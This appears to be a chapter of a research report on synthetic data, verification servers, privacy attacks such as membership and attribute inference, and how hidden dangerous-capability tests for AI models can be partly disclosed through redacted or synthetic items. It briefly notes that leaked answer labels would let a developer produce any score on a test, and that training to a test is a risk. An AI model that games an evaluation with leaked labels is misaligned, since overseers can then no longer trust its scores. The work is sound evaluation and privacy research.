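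Contestants seem to have exploited this weakness less than theory allows. Abhinav Aggarwal and colleagues proved in 2021 that a single log-loss score can reveal every label if the numbers have unlimited precision, and they designed versions of the method that tolerate some noise. But Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred contests on the platform Kaggle and found little evidence that contestants had substantially overfitted to the public scores.

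These methods require choosing the answers and seeing the score each time. Readers of a model report can't do this, because they see only one or a few scores for answers that the model gave in private. The risk is greater when one organization holds the test and another controls the model, because the second could submit answers of its choosing and study the scores. Limiting the number of scored runs and rounding the scores would reduce what it could learn.

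Even then it would learn only labels. For a multiple-choice test, these are the letters of the correct options, and for a refusal test such as BioTIER, they show which prompts a model should refuse. Revealing the labels can spoil the test, because a developer that has them can produce whatever score it wants. But a reader who knows that the answer to question 17 is C learns nothing about biology without the question.

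The census attack recovered age, sex, race and ethnicity because the Bureau had counted people by those characteristics. It could not have recovered an answer that had no effect on the tables, however much computing it used. Test scores likewise depend on the grades and not on the wording of the questions, so nobody can reconstruct the text of an unseen question from scores alone.

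## How statistical agencies make synthetic data and measure its usefulness

Published tables limit researchers to the breakdowns an agency chose. To test their own ideas, researchers need individual records, and some agencies now offer artificial ones. An agency makes this synthetic data by fitting a statistical model to its confidential records and drawing new records from the model. If the model is good, analyzing the artificial records should give much the same answer as analyzing the real ones.

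Jerome Reiter's *Synthetic Data* traces the method to two proposals in a 1993 issue of the *Journal of Official Statistics*. Donald Rubin suggested that agencies publish only artificial records. An agency would pick new people from the list it had used to choose its survey sample, use a model to fill in how they might have answered, and publish several files made this way. Roderick Little suggested keeping the people who took the survey and replacing only some of their answers. Statisticians now call Rubin's files fully synthetic and Little's partially synthetic. The US Federal Reserve uses Little's approach in its Survey of Consumer Finances to replace dollar amounts that carry a high risk of disclosure.

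A partially synthetic file depends less on the model than a fully synthetic one does, because much of its data is real, but an outsider may be able to match the real values to a named person. A fully synthetic file has no real records to match, though it can still reveal information about people in other ways.

### From confidential records to a combined result

Agencies usually build the model one variable at a time. For age, education and pay, the model is

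f(age, education, pay) = f(age) × f(education | age) × f(pay | age, education)

where f(education | age) means the distribution of education among people of a given age. To make one artificial person, the agency draws an age, then a level of education that is plausible at that age, then a plausible amount of pay for someone with both. It does this for every record, and then makes the whole file several times over with fresh random draws.

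A researcher runs the same analysis on each file as if it were real. Each of the m files gives an estimate, such as average pay, and a variance, which is the square of the estimate's standard error. The final estimate is the average of the m estimates. Its own variance, T, depends on v, the average of the m variances, and on b, the variance of the estimates from one file to the next. Reiter (2003), in *Inference for Partially Synthetic, Public Use Microdata Sets*, derived the formula for partially synthetic data and compared it with the existing one for fully synthetic data:

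Partially synthetic: T = v + b/m

Fully synthetic: T = (b − v) + b/m

Both formulas include b/m because the average of a few random files is partly random. The rest of each formula depends on who is in the files. Partially synthetic files always contain the people who took the survey, so v already measures the uncertainty from surveying only a sample. Each fully synthetic file contains a new sample of people, which adds random variation to b that the researcher removes by subtracting v.

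Suppose that five files give average pay of $46,000, $48,000, $50,000, $52,000 and $54,000. In thousands of dollars, the average is 50 and b is 10. If v is 3, then T is 3 + 10/5 = 5 for partially synthetic files and (10 − 3) + 10/5 = 9 for fully synthetic ones. The standard errors are therefore about $2,200 and $3,000. The confidence intervals differ even more, because five fully synthetic files give only a rough estimate of T. *Advancing Microdata Privacy Protection* (2023) adjusts for this, which gives a 95% interval of about $38,000 to $62,000. The interval for partially synthetic files is about $45,000 to $55,000.

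Applying the formula for fully synthetic data to partially synthetic data can produce a negative variance, which is impossible. Reiter simulated 5,000 surveys of 100 people and replaced 20 randomly chosen values in each. With the partially synthetic formula, 94.5% of the 95% intervals contained the true average, the same share as with the real data. The fully synthetic formula gave a negative variance in all 5,000 cases.

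The agency can also make mistakes before the researcher starts. In another simulation, Reiter replaced only the values above 10 but drew the replacements from the whole range of values. This lowered the average so much that only 21% of the intervals contained the true average.

Some statisticians think this framework is more complicated than necessary. *A simplified approach to generating synthetic data for disclosure control* (2014) derives variance estimates that need only one synthetic file, and argues that the usual distinction between fully and partially synthetic data is not meaningful.

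### Measuring usefulness

An agency can compare the whole synthetic file with the confidential one, or compare the results of one analysis run on both. *General and specific utility measures for synthetic data* (Snoke, Raab and colleagues, 2016) examines measures of both types.

For overall resemblance they use the propensity score mean squared error, or pMSE. The agency mixes the real and synthetic records and fits a model that tries to tell them apart. For each record, the model gives a probability p that the record is synthetic. The agency then calculates

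pMSE = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − c)²

where N is the number of records in the mixture and c is the share that are synthetic, usually one half. If the model can't tell the records apart, every p is 0.5 and the pMSE is 0. If it identifies every record with certainty, the pMSE is 0.25.

Even a synthetic file drawn from the correct model differs from the original by chance. Snoke and colleagues show that the pMSE of such a file should average (k − 1)/(8N) if the two files are the same size and the sorting model is a logistic regression with k coefficients. Dividing the actual pMSE by this figure gives a ratio that should be close to 1 for a good file.

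Snoke and colleagues tested the ratio on simulated files of 5,000 records and ten variables, in which every pair of variables had the same correlation. The ratio averaged about 1 for synthetic files that reproduced the correlations. For synthetic files that had the right average and spread for each variable but ignored the correlations, it was 105 when the true correlations were 0.5 and 21 when they were 0.1. The ratio revealed the missing correlations because the sorting model included pairs of variables. A model that used only the average of each variable would have detected almost nothing wrong.

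For a similar ratio, *Utility and Disclosure Risk for Differentially Private Synthetic Categorical Data* (2022) gives the rule of thumb that files below 10 produce useful results and files below 30 are generally usable. The file with a ratio of 21 would be generally usable by that standard, yet a researcher studying those weak correlations would find none of them.

For a single analysis, researchers often measure confidence interval overlap. Suppose that the confidential data give an interval from L to U and the synthetic data give one from L* to U*. The length they share is

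S = min(U, U*) − max(L, L*)

and the overlap is the average of S as a fraction of each interval:

½ × [S/(U − L) + S/(U* − L*)]

If the confidential interval is 10 to 20 and the synthetic one is 14 to 26, they share 6 units. That is 60% of the first and 50% of the second, so the overlap score is their average, 0.55. Identical intervals score 1, and intervals with a gap between them score below zero.

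Snoke and colleagues recommend using both types of measure. An agency can't test every analysis someone might run, and a high overlap may be misleading if the agency tests only the analyses it had in mind when it built the model.

### Weighing usefulness against risk

In 2001 George Duncan, Sallie Keller-McNulty and Lynne Stokes proposed a risk-utility map, a chart of how useful each possible release is and how much it might disclose. Suppose a synthetic file has an overlap of 0.55 for an important analysis, and someone using the file guesses incomes correctly for 30% of the people in the confidential data and 20% of similar people who are not in it. The extra 10 percentage points are due to people's own records, so the agency plots the file at a usefulness of 0.55 and a risk of 10 points. A more detailed model might produce a file at 0.80 and 25 points. An agency that accepts at most 15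 points of risk would publish the first file.

Testing a method at one setting reveals little about it, because an agency can usually apply the method more or less strongly. Sarmin, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data*, criticize an earlier study for comparing synthetic data with k-anonymity only at k = 10. K-anonymity blurs records until each one matches at least k − 1 others. Sarmin and colleagues tested several settings and found that synthetic data gave the better trade-off between privacy and usefulness.

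### Two files from the Census Bureau

The SIPP Synthetic Beta imitates a confidential file that links a household survey, the Survey of Income and Program Participation, to tax records of earnings and Social Security records of benefits. The Census Bureau made the first version in 2003. Version 7, from 2018, describes about 783,000 people. Stanley and Totty, in *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, call it fully synthetic because the Bureau modeled every value. They use the term more broadly than Rubin did, since the file still starts from the people in the survey.

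The Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database has 21 million records of workplaces such as shops and factories from 1976 to 2000, with figures such as employment and payroll. The real database comes from tax files, and even the fact that a business filed taxes is confidential. Reiter explains that with older methods, the Bureau would have had to swap so many values, or add so much noise to disguise the largest employers, that the data would have been of little use. A synthetic file was the only public version that the Bureau and the Internal Revenue Service would accept.

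Researchers could use the files on a Cornell University server, which opened around 2007 with the household data and later added the business data. They wrote their analyses there and sent the code to Census Bureau staff, who ran it on the confidential records, reviewed the output for disclosure risks and returned what they could release. The Bureau calls this validation. Vilhuber, who helped set up and maintain the server, reports in *Using containers for analysis validation at scale* (2024) that it had about 300 registered users by the time it closed.

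Many researchers only tried out the data. The preliminary paper *Usage and outcomes of the Synthetic Data Server* (Vilhuber and Abowd, 2015) counted 79 projects that used the business file, of which five had requested validation. In 60% of the requests, the researchers wanted more results than the Bureau's disclosure rules allowed. The Bureau had also turned down 21 of 100 applications for access because the file lacked the necessary data, most often geographic detail. Some researchers used the synthetic files to prepare their work while they waited months for access to the real records. According to Vilhuber, almost none of the published articles relied on the synthetic results.

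Stanley and Totty, who work at the Census Bureau, ran a range of typical economic analyses on version 7 of the household file and on the confidential data behind it. For 94 regression estimates, they compared the conclusions a researcher would have drawn from each.

| Conclusion from the synthetic data | Estimates |
|---|---|
| Same as from the confidential data | 59 |
| Missed a statistically significant relationship | 31 |
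| Found a significant relationship where the confidential data showed none | 2 |
| Found a significant relationship in the opposite direction | 2 |

The synthetic data were more accurate for simple descriptions such as medians and averages, where the typical error was 8%, than for regressions, where it was 24%. Stanley and Totty conclude that the file performs quite well, and they regard its accuracy as a minimum for what newer methods could achieve. But the synthetic data led to the same conclusion as the real data in 63% of cases, which is modest for a researcher who can't check the results. Most of the errors were failures to show a real relationship, so the synthetic data are more likely to be right when they show a relationship than when they don't.

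Accuracy also varied greatly between projects. Vilhuber reports average interval overlaps ranging from 0.10 to 0.87 across six validation requests. Both extremes came from the business file, so the same file would look excellent or nearly useless on a risk-utility map, depending on the analysis.

The Cornell server closed in 2022. Since July 2024, researchers have been able to apply directly to the U.S. Census Bureau for the household file. The Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data* page, last revised in July 2025, still offers version 7, with earnings records that end in 2014. The Bureau validates results for free as its resources permit, and simple requests can take as little as seven business days. It strongly urges researchers not to publish without this check.

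The business file has changed less. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database* page calls the file experimental and mentions research on a differentially private version that covers more recent years. The Trump administration's June 2026 order against statistical noise may prevent the Bureau from releasing that version. It is unclear whether the Bureau still validates results from the business file.

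### Relationships that the model leaves out

One of the validation requests shows how a synthetic file can mislead. The economist Marianne Bertrand and two colleagues studied how couples' income divides between husband and wife. In several data sets, the number of couples dropped sharply at the point where the wife began to earn more than half. As Vilhuber and Abowd recount, an early version of the SIPP Synthetic Beta showed no such drop, but the Bureau found one when it ran the same analysis on the confidential records.

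The economists could not have told from the synthetic file alone that it was wrong. They had reason to doubt it because they had other data, and they could settle the question because the Bureau was willing to check. Reiter states the general rule that relationships missing from the model are also missing from the synthetic data.

Stanley and Totty found the same pattern on a larger scale. Analyses that followed a person's earnings over time did poorly, perhaps because the Bureau had mainly modeled how much people earned each year rather than how their earnings changed from year to year. When Stanley and Totty added outside data that the Bureau had not used in its model, the synthetic results were almost unrelated to the real ones.

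This limitation is especially serious for an audit, because auditors often look for problems the publisher overlooked, and the publisher is unlikely to have modeled a relationship it did not think of. Finding nothing wrong in the synthetic data is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong in the hidden data. Invented test questions have a similar weakness, since their writer can only copy the features of the real questions that seemed important.

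Snoke and colleagues warn that if an agency builds its model around the analysis a researcher has in mind, the synthetic data may falsely confirm that analysis. The researcher's usual checks would miss any more complicated pattern because the agency left it out of the synthetic data. An auditor who tells the publisher what they plan to test would face the same risk. Stanley and Totty suggest that agencies publish information about their models so that researchers can judge whether the models cover a planned analysis. An auditor could use this information to identify questions the synthetic data cannot answer, but would still need someone with access to the real records to answer them.

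### Verification servers

Validation gives a researcher the confidential result after a disclosure review. In 2009 Reiter, Anna Oganian and Alan Karr proposed a more limited service called a verification server. The server runs an analysis on both the synthetic and the confidential data and reports only how well the two results match, for example as an interval overlap.

Even a limited answer reveals something about the confidential records. Suppose a server accurately reports whether a group's average pay is above a figure the researcher chooses. Each answer can halve the range of possible values, so ten answers can narrow it about a thousandfold. If the group has only one member, the researcher has learned that person's pay.

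*Providing Access to Confidential Research Data Through Synthesis and Verification* (Barrientos, Bolton and colleagues, 2017) describes a differentially private way to answer such questions and tests it on the records of 3.5 million US federal employees. A researcher might ask whether employees of one race earn at least 1% less than white employees of the same sex, after allowing for age, education, occupation and workplace. The server divides the employees at random into, say, 50 subsets and estimates the pay gap in each. It counts the subsets in which the gap is at least 1%, adds random noise to the count, and uses the result to estimate the probability that the gap is at least 1%. Each employee is in only one subset, so changing one person's record can change the count by at most 1. Noise with an average size of 1/ε is therefore enough to satisfy differential privacy.

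| Employees | Pay gap in the synthetic data | Server's estimate | Pay gap in the confidential data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 2.1% | 0.99 | 3.6% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native women | 0.9% | 0.97 | 2.7% |
| Asian women | 1.1% | 0.42 | 1.0% |
| Black women | About zero | 0.003 | 0.3% |

For American Indian and Alaska Native women, the gap was just below 1% in the synthetic data, and the server correctly indicated that the real gap was larger. For Asian women, the real gap was almost exactly 1%, so an uncertain answer was appropriate.

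Each answer adds its ε to the total, so the agency has to ration answers. If ε is 0.5 for each answer, six answers bring the total to 3, the level at which differential privacy no longer limited the snooper described earlier. Researchers also have to choose their questions carefully. Suppose they want to know whether a pay gap followed the expected trend over several periods. Asking about all the periods at once adds ε only once, but a negative answer won't show which period was different. Asking about each period separately would show this, but adds ε every time.

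Staff time has been a further obstacle. Census Bureau employees checked and ran researchers' code by hand, and the code often failed because of missing files or different software versions. Vilhuber proposes that researchers submit their code in containers, which bundle a program with the software it needs. He still expects the review of results to remain the main bottleneck until agencies can automate it. An IRS (2024) presentation describes a prototype validation server that automatically adds noise to results to reduce the work of reviewing them.

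Barrientos and colleagues' method also needs many records. Dividing a 60-item test into 50 groups would leave one or two items in each, too few to estimate anything useful. With six groups of ten items, the count could be no higher than 6, and at an ε of 0.5 the noise would change it by 2 on average.

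## Attacks on synthetic data

Synthetic records can reveal information about real people, even though they describe nobody in particular. Researchers have tested this by attacking synthetic data themselves. In a membership inference experiment, the attacker has someone's record and tries to work out whether it was in the confidential data. In an attribute inference experiment, the attacker knows most of a record and tries to work out the rest. Success depends on how unusual the record is, how much synthetic data the publisher releases and how much the attacker knows beforehand.

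### Unusual records

Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022), in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, measured how much safer it is to publish synthetic data than the raw data. In their experiment, an attacker names a target record. A data holder flips a coin to decide whether to add the target or some other record to a data set of 999 people, and then publishes either the raw data or a synthetic version. The attacker guesses whether the target is in it. The attacker's advantage is

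P(guesses "present" when the target is present) − P(guesses "present" when it is absent)

An attacker with the raw data can look up the target, so the attacker's advantage is 1. The privacy gain from publishing synthetic data is therefore 1 minus the attacker's advantage with the synthetic data. A gain of 1 means the attacker can do no better than guess, and a gain of 0 means the synthetic data protect the target no better than the raw data would.

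Stadler and colleagues ran the experiment on Texas hospital records and US census data. In each dataset, they used five randomly chosen targets and five outliers with rare characteristics, such as very high hospital charges. The attacker knew which method the data holder used and had 10,000 similar records to practice on.

The random targets were almost perfectly protected, but the outliers were not. In the simplest version of the attack, four of the five Texas outliers had an average gain below 0.8 with all three ordinary generators tested. One had a gain below 0.005 with CTGAN, a neural network. A single very large hospital bill can raise the synthetic charges, and the attacker looks for that effect.

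The data holder could not easily have predicted which records would be exposed. Three of the Texas outliers had gains below 0.3 with CTGAN, but gains of up to 0.77 with a simple generator that draws each column separately. On the census data, the simple generator gave every outlier a gain of at least 0.64 against one version of the attack. When the attacker looked at correlations between columns instead, the lowest gain fell below 0.32 and a different person was the most exposed, even though the generator ignores correlations.

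Older methods of anonymization were more predictable. Stadler and colleagues used a procedure that groups values, caps large numbers and deletes records with rare characteristics. Outliers likely to be deleted had privacy gains of at least 0.8, while the other three outliers had gains of 0.3 or less against at least one version of the attack. A synthetic file protected those three better, but it gave one of the outliers likely to be deleted a gain of only 0.62, compared with 1.0 under the older procedure.

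Sarmin and colleagues, who found that synthetic data gave the better trade-off, argue that this experiment made the attack too easy. They say the data sets without the target contained no outliers, so the attacker only had to detect whether an outlier was present. When they put a different outlier into those data sets, the attacker often mistook it for the target, and the privacy gain rose considerably. They also object that Stadler and colleagues capped extreme values before anonymizing the data by the older method but not before making the synthetic data.

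Both objections have some merit, but Sarmin and colleagues infer the lack of outliers partly from average charges, which don't clearly support that inference. Their average accommodation charge for the full population, $10,049, is within the range of $9,000 to $11,000 that Stadler and colleagues reported for their samples. The distinction between one outlier and another may also matter less for a hidden test, because a reader who learns that the test contains some item of a rare and dangerous kind has learned something sensitive, even without knowing which item it is.

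### Recovering a hidden attribute

Stadler and colleagues also tried to infer hospital patients' race from their other details. For the outlier they examined most closely, the attacker guessed about as well when the patient was not in the data, so the guesses relied mostly on general patterns. As with smoking and cancer, most statisticians would not count this as a breach.

Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher (2023), in *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data*, designed an experiment that rules out such patterns. They took 1,000 real records, chose one at random from those with a unique combination of other attributes, and replaced its secret attribute with the result of a coin flip. They then generated synthetic data from the altered file. A coin flip has nothing to do with a person's age or job, so an attacker who guesses correctly much more than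 half the time must be getting the information from that person's record.

The attacker has the synthetic data and every attribute of all 1,000 people except the secret one, but does not know how the data holder made the synthetic data. The attacker treats the synthetic file as a large set of slightly inaccurate tables, much like the tables in the 2010 census study. Suppose the secret attribute is sex, and the attacker knows that the real file has 50 married, employed people. If 60% of the married, employed people in the synthetic file are women, then about 30 of those 50 are probably women. One such estimate reveals little about any individual, but thousands of overlapping estimates may leave few ways to fill in the secret column.

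Annamalai and colleagues ran the experiment 500 times on each of two data sets, Californian records from the American Community Survey and calls to the San Francisco Fire Department. The table shows how often the attacker was right against RAP, a generator designed to reproduce tables accurately.

| Synthetic records released | Survey records | Fire department records |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.4% | 54.8% |
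| 1,000 | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 87.4% | 94.8% |

These targets were not outliers, so the results show that synthetic data can expose ordinary people too. But the attacker knew much more than the one in the experiment by Stadler and colleagues.

Releasing fewer records made the attack less successful but the data less useful. With 100 synthetic survey records, the average error in RAP's tables was 47%. CTGAN resisted the attack even with a million records, but its tables were never accurate enough to be useful. Annamalai and colleagues found no setting without differential privacy in which a generator kept both attackers' accuracy below 60% and average errors below 20%. They acknowledge that there is no agreed level at which an attack becomes a serious breach.

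### Why distance from real records is not enough

Many companies that sell synthetic data software check privacy by measuring how similar the synthetic records are to real ones, usually by the distance from each synthetic record to the closest real record. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) sets aside half of the real records before training the generator. If about 50% of the synthetic records are closer to a training record than to a held-out one, the generator has probably not copied its training data. A common variant measures the distances from synthetic records and from held-out records to the training data, and requires that the closest synthetic records be no nearer than the closest held-out ones, usually judged at the 5th percentile.

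This is a reasonable check for wholesale copying, but *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2023) shows that obviously unsafe releases can pass it. If a company published the held-out records themselves, the two sets of distances would be identical and the release would pass, even though every record belongs to a real person. A file containing slightly altered copies of all the outliers would also pass if the company padded it with enough harmless records. Some companies delete synthetic records that are too close to real ones, but this can leave visible gaps where the real records are. The 2021 proposal had included a warning against deleting exact matches for a similar reason.

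Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, tested how often such failures occur with ordinary generators. They used three generators to make synthetic versions of each of three data sets, then attacked those versions. In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic file passed a strict version of the test that combined three similarity measures. The attacker knew the method and had similar records to practise on.

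Yao and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the target present than to one with it absent. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. For one combination, they attacked all 1,000 training records. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54, although every file had passed. The average distance to the closest record also failed to predict which records were at risk.

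Their clearest example is a person in the census data whose country of birth was recorded as "Holland-Netherlands", an entry nobody else had. When the person's record was in the training data, 92% of the synthetic files included the entry, and when it was not, none did. But the synthetic records with the entry differed from the real one in other ways, so they were not especially close to it. A measure that weighs all columns equally can easily miss a single revealing detail, and a hazardous test item may well differ from a harmless one by only one detail.

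The results of a similarity check can leak information. Ganev and De Cristofaro studied an attacker who could repeatedly generate data, alter it and see its similarity scores. The attacker benefited mainly from the repeated queries, as did the contestants who exploited leaderboards. With thousands of scores, the attacker recovered between 78% and 100% of the outliers, depending on the data and the generator. With only one synthetic file and its scores, the attacker recovered 8–17% of the outliers in the smallest census data set, with many false guesses, and none in the larger data sets.

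### Synthetic text

Test items are mostly written text, not rows in a table. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) studied what text written by a language model reveals about its source texts. They further trained Mistral-7B on about 43,000 movie review excerpts or 120,000 news articles, then had it write a synthetic collection of the same size. Before training, they flipped a coin for each of 1,000 test passages, known as canaries, to decide whether to add it to the training data. They repeated each added canary 12 times in the main experiment. The attacker then tried to identify the added canaries.

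| Source texts | AUC with the synthetic text only | AUC with access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 0.68 | 0.99 |

These results are for canaries that resembled the other source texts. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often to be as easy to detect from the synthetic text as from the model itself. The synthetic text therefore leaks information, but much less than the model does.

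The synthetic text rarely leaked information by copying it. In a related experiment with 50-word canaries, the synthetic movie reviews contained on average 4.9 of a canary's four-word sequences if the canary was in the source texts and 4.1 if it was not. Eight-word sequences from the canary almost never appeared in either case. The attack relied on slight changes in how often pairs of words occurred together, which a person reading the reviews would not notice.

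Unusual texts were also less exposed than unusual rows in a table. The model memorized strange canaries very well, but it seldom wrote anything like them when asked for an ordinary review. As the canaries became stranger, attacks on the model improved, while attacks on the synthetic text fell to the level of guessing. The most exposed canaries tended to begin like ordinary text and end with something unusual. This is a concern for technical questions, which may begin conventionally and then depend on a rare detail.

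Amin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, developed an audit for synthetic text that needs neither canaries nor access to the model. The data holder randomly sets aside some of the real texts and generates synthetic text from the rest. The auditor then looks for rare details from the real texts that reappear in the synthetic text, such as a phone number, an unusual phrase or the meaning of a whole document. Some matches, which they call phantoms, occur by chance with texts the generator never used. In a set of financial texts, 271 of 763 matches of personal information were phantoms, so counting every match would have overstated the leak. They caution that an audit can find evidence of a leak but cannot prove there is none.

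A reader can learn a dangerous procedure from synthetic text even if the generator wrote it by coincidence. This differs from a phantom in personal data, such as a stranger's phone number, which reveals nothing from the confidential data. A developer would therefore need to screen the synthetic text for hazardous content whether or not it came from the hidden items.

### What differentially private generation guarantees

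With synthetic data, differential privacy applies to the generator, so once the generator is trained, the data holder can draw any number of records from it without weakening the guarantee. For text, a developer can add noise while training a language model on the private documents, or have a public model write candidate texts and use the private documents, with noise, to choose which to keep.

The guarantee caps the attacker's advantage in the coin-flip experiment at e^ε − 1, so if ε is 0.1, the privacy gain should be at least 0.89. Stadler and colleagues tested two generators at this setting and found that two of the five Texas outliers had gains below 0.1. The software took the range of each numerical column and the list of possible categories directly from the confidential data, without adding noise, so one person with an extreme hospital bill could change the range. After they corrected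 this, most of the outliers had the promised protection.

Sarmin and colleagues offer another explanation, that the limit applies only if the data sets with and without the target have the same distribution. This is unconvincing because the definition of differential privacy covers every pair of data sets that differ in one record, however unusual that record. The case for checking the software is stronger. *SynBench* (2025), a benchmark for differentially private text, compares the success of attacks on outlier texts with the theoretical limit at each ε.

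Correcting the software made the synthetic data less accurate. When Stadler and colleagues gave an ordinary generator price ranges from a separate set of patients, the average accommodation charge in its output was about $215,000 too high. With ranges taken from the confidential data, the error fell to $9,000. But those ranges also left three of the five outliers with privacy gains of 0.35 or less, even with the differentially private generator.

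Stadler and colleagues also trained software to predict which of five levels of mortality risk a patient faced, and tested it on real patients from the following year.

| Data used for training | Accuracy with 1,000 records | Accuracy with 5,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Synthetic data, no differential privacy | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| Synthetic data, ε = 10 | 62.0% | 68.4% |

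Compared with a similar generator that did not use it, differential privacy lowered accuracy by six percentage points with 1,000 records, but by only half a point with 5,000.

An ε of 10 is too large to guarantee much, but it can still help in practice. In the experiment by Annamalai and colleagues, a differentially private version of RAP with an ε of 10 reduced the attacker's accuracy on the survey records from 87.4% to 49%, which is no better than guessing. At an ε of 100, the same method gave a better combination of privacy and accuracy than any ordinary generator they tested, though only on the survey data. These results only cover the attacks the researchers tried.

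Publishing anything else computed from the real records can cancel the protection of differential privacy. Ganev and De Cristofaro recovered more than 95% of their targets from differentially private generators with an ε of 0.1 or 1, because the similarity scores computed from the real records were exact. They also warn that differentially private data may still expose secrets shared by many records, such as a company's internal terms.

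### How realistic are the attackers?

Defenders of synthetic data argue that these experiments give attackers too much help. Boudewijn and colleagues note that attacks often work only if the attacker has considerable information, as the experiments also show. Some of these researchers work for Aindo, a company that sells synthetic data software.

| Experiment | What the attacker has | What the attacker learns |
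|---|---|---|
| Stadler and colleagues | Synthetic data, the method, 10,000 similar records and the target's record | Whether the target was in the data |
| Annamalai and colleagues | Synthetic data and all but one attribute of every real record | The missing attribute of one record |
| Ganev and De Cristofaro | Repeated access to the generator and exact similarity scores | Most of the outliers' full records |
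| Yao and colleagues | Synthetic data, the method, similar records and the target's record | Whether the target was in the data |
| Meeus and colleagues | Synthetic text, the canaries and four models trained on the same source texts | Which canaries were in the source texts |

Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers would rarely have so much information, and say they aimed to test a worst case. Annamalai and colleagues defend their assumption by pointing out that agencies sometimes publish several files about the same people. The Survey of Income and Program Participation, for example, is available both as ordinary records and as the synthetic file linked to tax data.

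The average risk can also be low. Randomly chosen people were almost perfectly protected in the experiments by Stadler and colleagues, and in the fullest test by Yao and colleagues, the attack's AUC was below 0.6 for 800 of the 1,000 people. An agency might reasonably accept a low average risk for data that are not very sensitive, but it is a weaker defense for a hazardous test, because exposing one item could do most of the harm.

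Boudewijn and colleagues suggested in 2023 that distance measures should predict the success of attacks well, because many attacks also look for the closest records. Results from Yao and colleagues two years later are strong evidence against this. Better generators are a more promising defence. Sarmin and colleagues cite research in which a differentially private image generator achieved strong privacy and high usefulness, though this may not hold for test questions.

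### A few hundred items

Nobody ran these attacks on a hidden capability test, and some of them would reveal little about one. A membership inference attacker already has the item, so success would only confirm that the test includes it. Confirmation could still draw attention to a dangerous subject or help a developer train for the test. The attribute attack chooses between two known values, but the hazardous part of a written question could be almost anything.

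Having few items makes other problems worse. In a set of 300, each item has more than three times the weight of a record in a file of 1,000, and differential privacy already reduced the usefulness of synthetic data much more with 1,000 records than with 5,000. Repetition could also matter, because the canaries that Meeus and colleagues detected appeared 12 times each, and a dangerous fact might appear in a dozen items. The comparison is loose because the canaries were word-for-word copies, while the items would state or use the fact in different ways.

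An audit like the one by Amin and colleagues would also have little data. Suppose a developer generates synthetic items from 150 hidden items and sets the other 150 aside. In the synthetic items, the auditor finds rare details from six of the items used and two of those set aside. This would be weak evidence of a leak, because if all eight matches were coincidences, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 29% of the time.

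## Redacted, proxy and synthetic items in dangerous capability tests

An example item can show an outsider how technical a question is and what a good answer looks like, which a topic label or a score can't. How much it shows depends on whether it is a redacted question, a proxy on a safer subject or a synthetic imitation.

| Kind of item | Difficulty | Relevance to the threat | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
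| Redacted | Shows the size and format of the task, but not how obscure the missing facts are | Shows the type of task, but not the particular hazard | Shows the shape of a good answer, but not whether it is correct |
| Proxy | Fully visible, but for a different subject | Depends on whether skill in the safer subject carries over | Any specialist in the safer subject can check it |
| Synthetic | Visible, but may not match the hidden items | Limited to the features that the writer thought to copy | Visible, but the hidden items may have a different answer key |

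### What survives redaction

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, includes an invented example of a well-redacted item. The question asks for a detailed protocol for altering a pathogen, with the pathogen and the trait blacked out. The answer should cover four listed points and assume access to a high-containment laboratory. Most of the sample answer is also redacted, but labels describe the redacted parts, such as four protocol steps of about 600 words.

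A reader can tell from this that the test demands a long written plan and not just recall of a fact. The reader can also judge part of the test's relevance without knowing the pathogen. In a separate example, McCaslin and colleagues describe a threat from novices with about $15,000 to spend. If a developer offered the redacted question as evidence about those novices, a reader could object that they would be unlikely to have such a laboratory.

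Difficulty is harder to judge, because the missing facts could be in a textbook or known to only a few specialists. The example's 54th-percentile difficulty rating only ranks it within its own test, so a reader still needs human scores to know whether the test is hard. The grading is also mostly hidden. The sample answer is labeled "high-scoring", but a reader can't see which details earned the marks or whether they are correct.

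The published examples that remain readable after redaction may also be less dangerous than the rest of the test. The most hazardous questions lose the most text, and the Frontier Model Forum advises developers not to publish an example that redaction can't make safe.

A single example shows little about the variety of questions in a test, even if it is drawn at random. If 30% of a test's questions ask for simple facts, one random question has a 70% chance of not being one of them. With nine random questions, the number that BioTIER publishes, the chance that none ask for simple facts falls to 4%. These odds apply only to random draws, and developers normally pick their examples.

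### Examples and descriptions in model reports

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found no example questions in three model reports from spring 2025. It argues that developers could usually black out the sensitive parts of a question, such as the name of a pathogen, and that publishing one question carries much less risk of contamination than publishing a whole test.

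Both that paper and the STREAM standard cite OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, from 2024, as a precedent. OpenAI gave experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered biologically risky questions without refusing. OpenAI published one exchange with gray bars over some of the text. The exchange gives readers an idea of the help the experts received, but it is a sample of the model's output, not a test question with a grading rule.

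A critic of OpenAI's tests on a later model, o1-preview, had less information. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* judged the Gryphon questions harder than ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, because OpenAI described the Gryphon answers as "meant to be obscure to anyone not working in the field". The critic could not say exactly how hard the questions were because OpenAI and Gryphon had shared no examples.

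A good description can partly make up for withheld questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a virology test in which each question has four to ten statements and the model must mark all of them correctly. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right about once in 16 attempts, and a ten-statement question about once in a thousand. Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions. A reader can conclude from these details that the test is hard without seeing any of it.

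The same report covers a second test, on laboratory work with human pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons. That choice makes the test relevant to the threat. The description doesn't show whether a typical question concerns a step that would matter to an attacker, though an example might.

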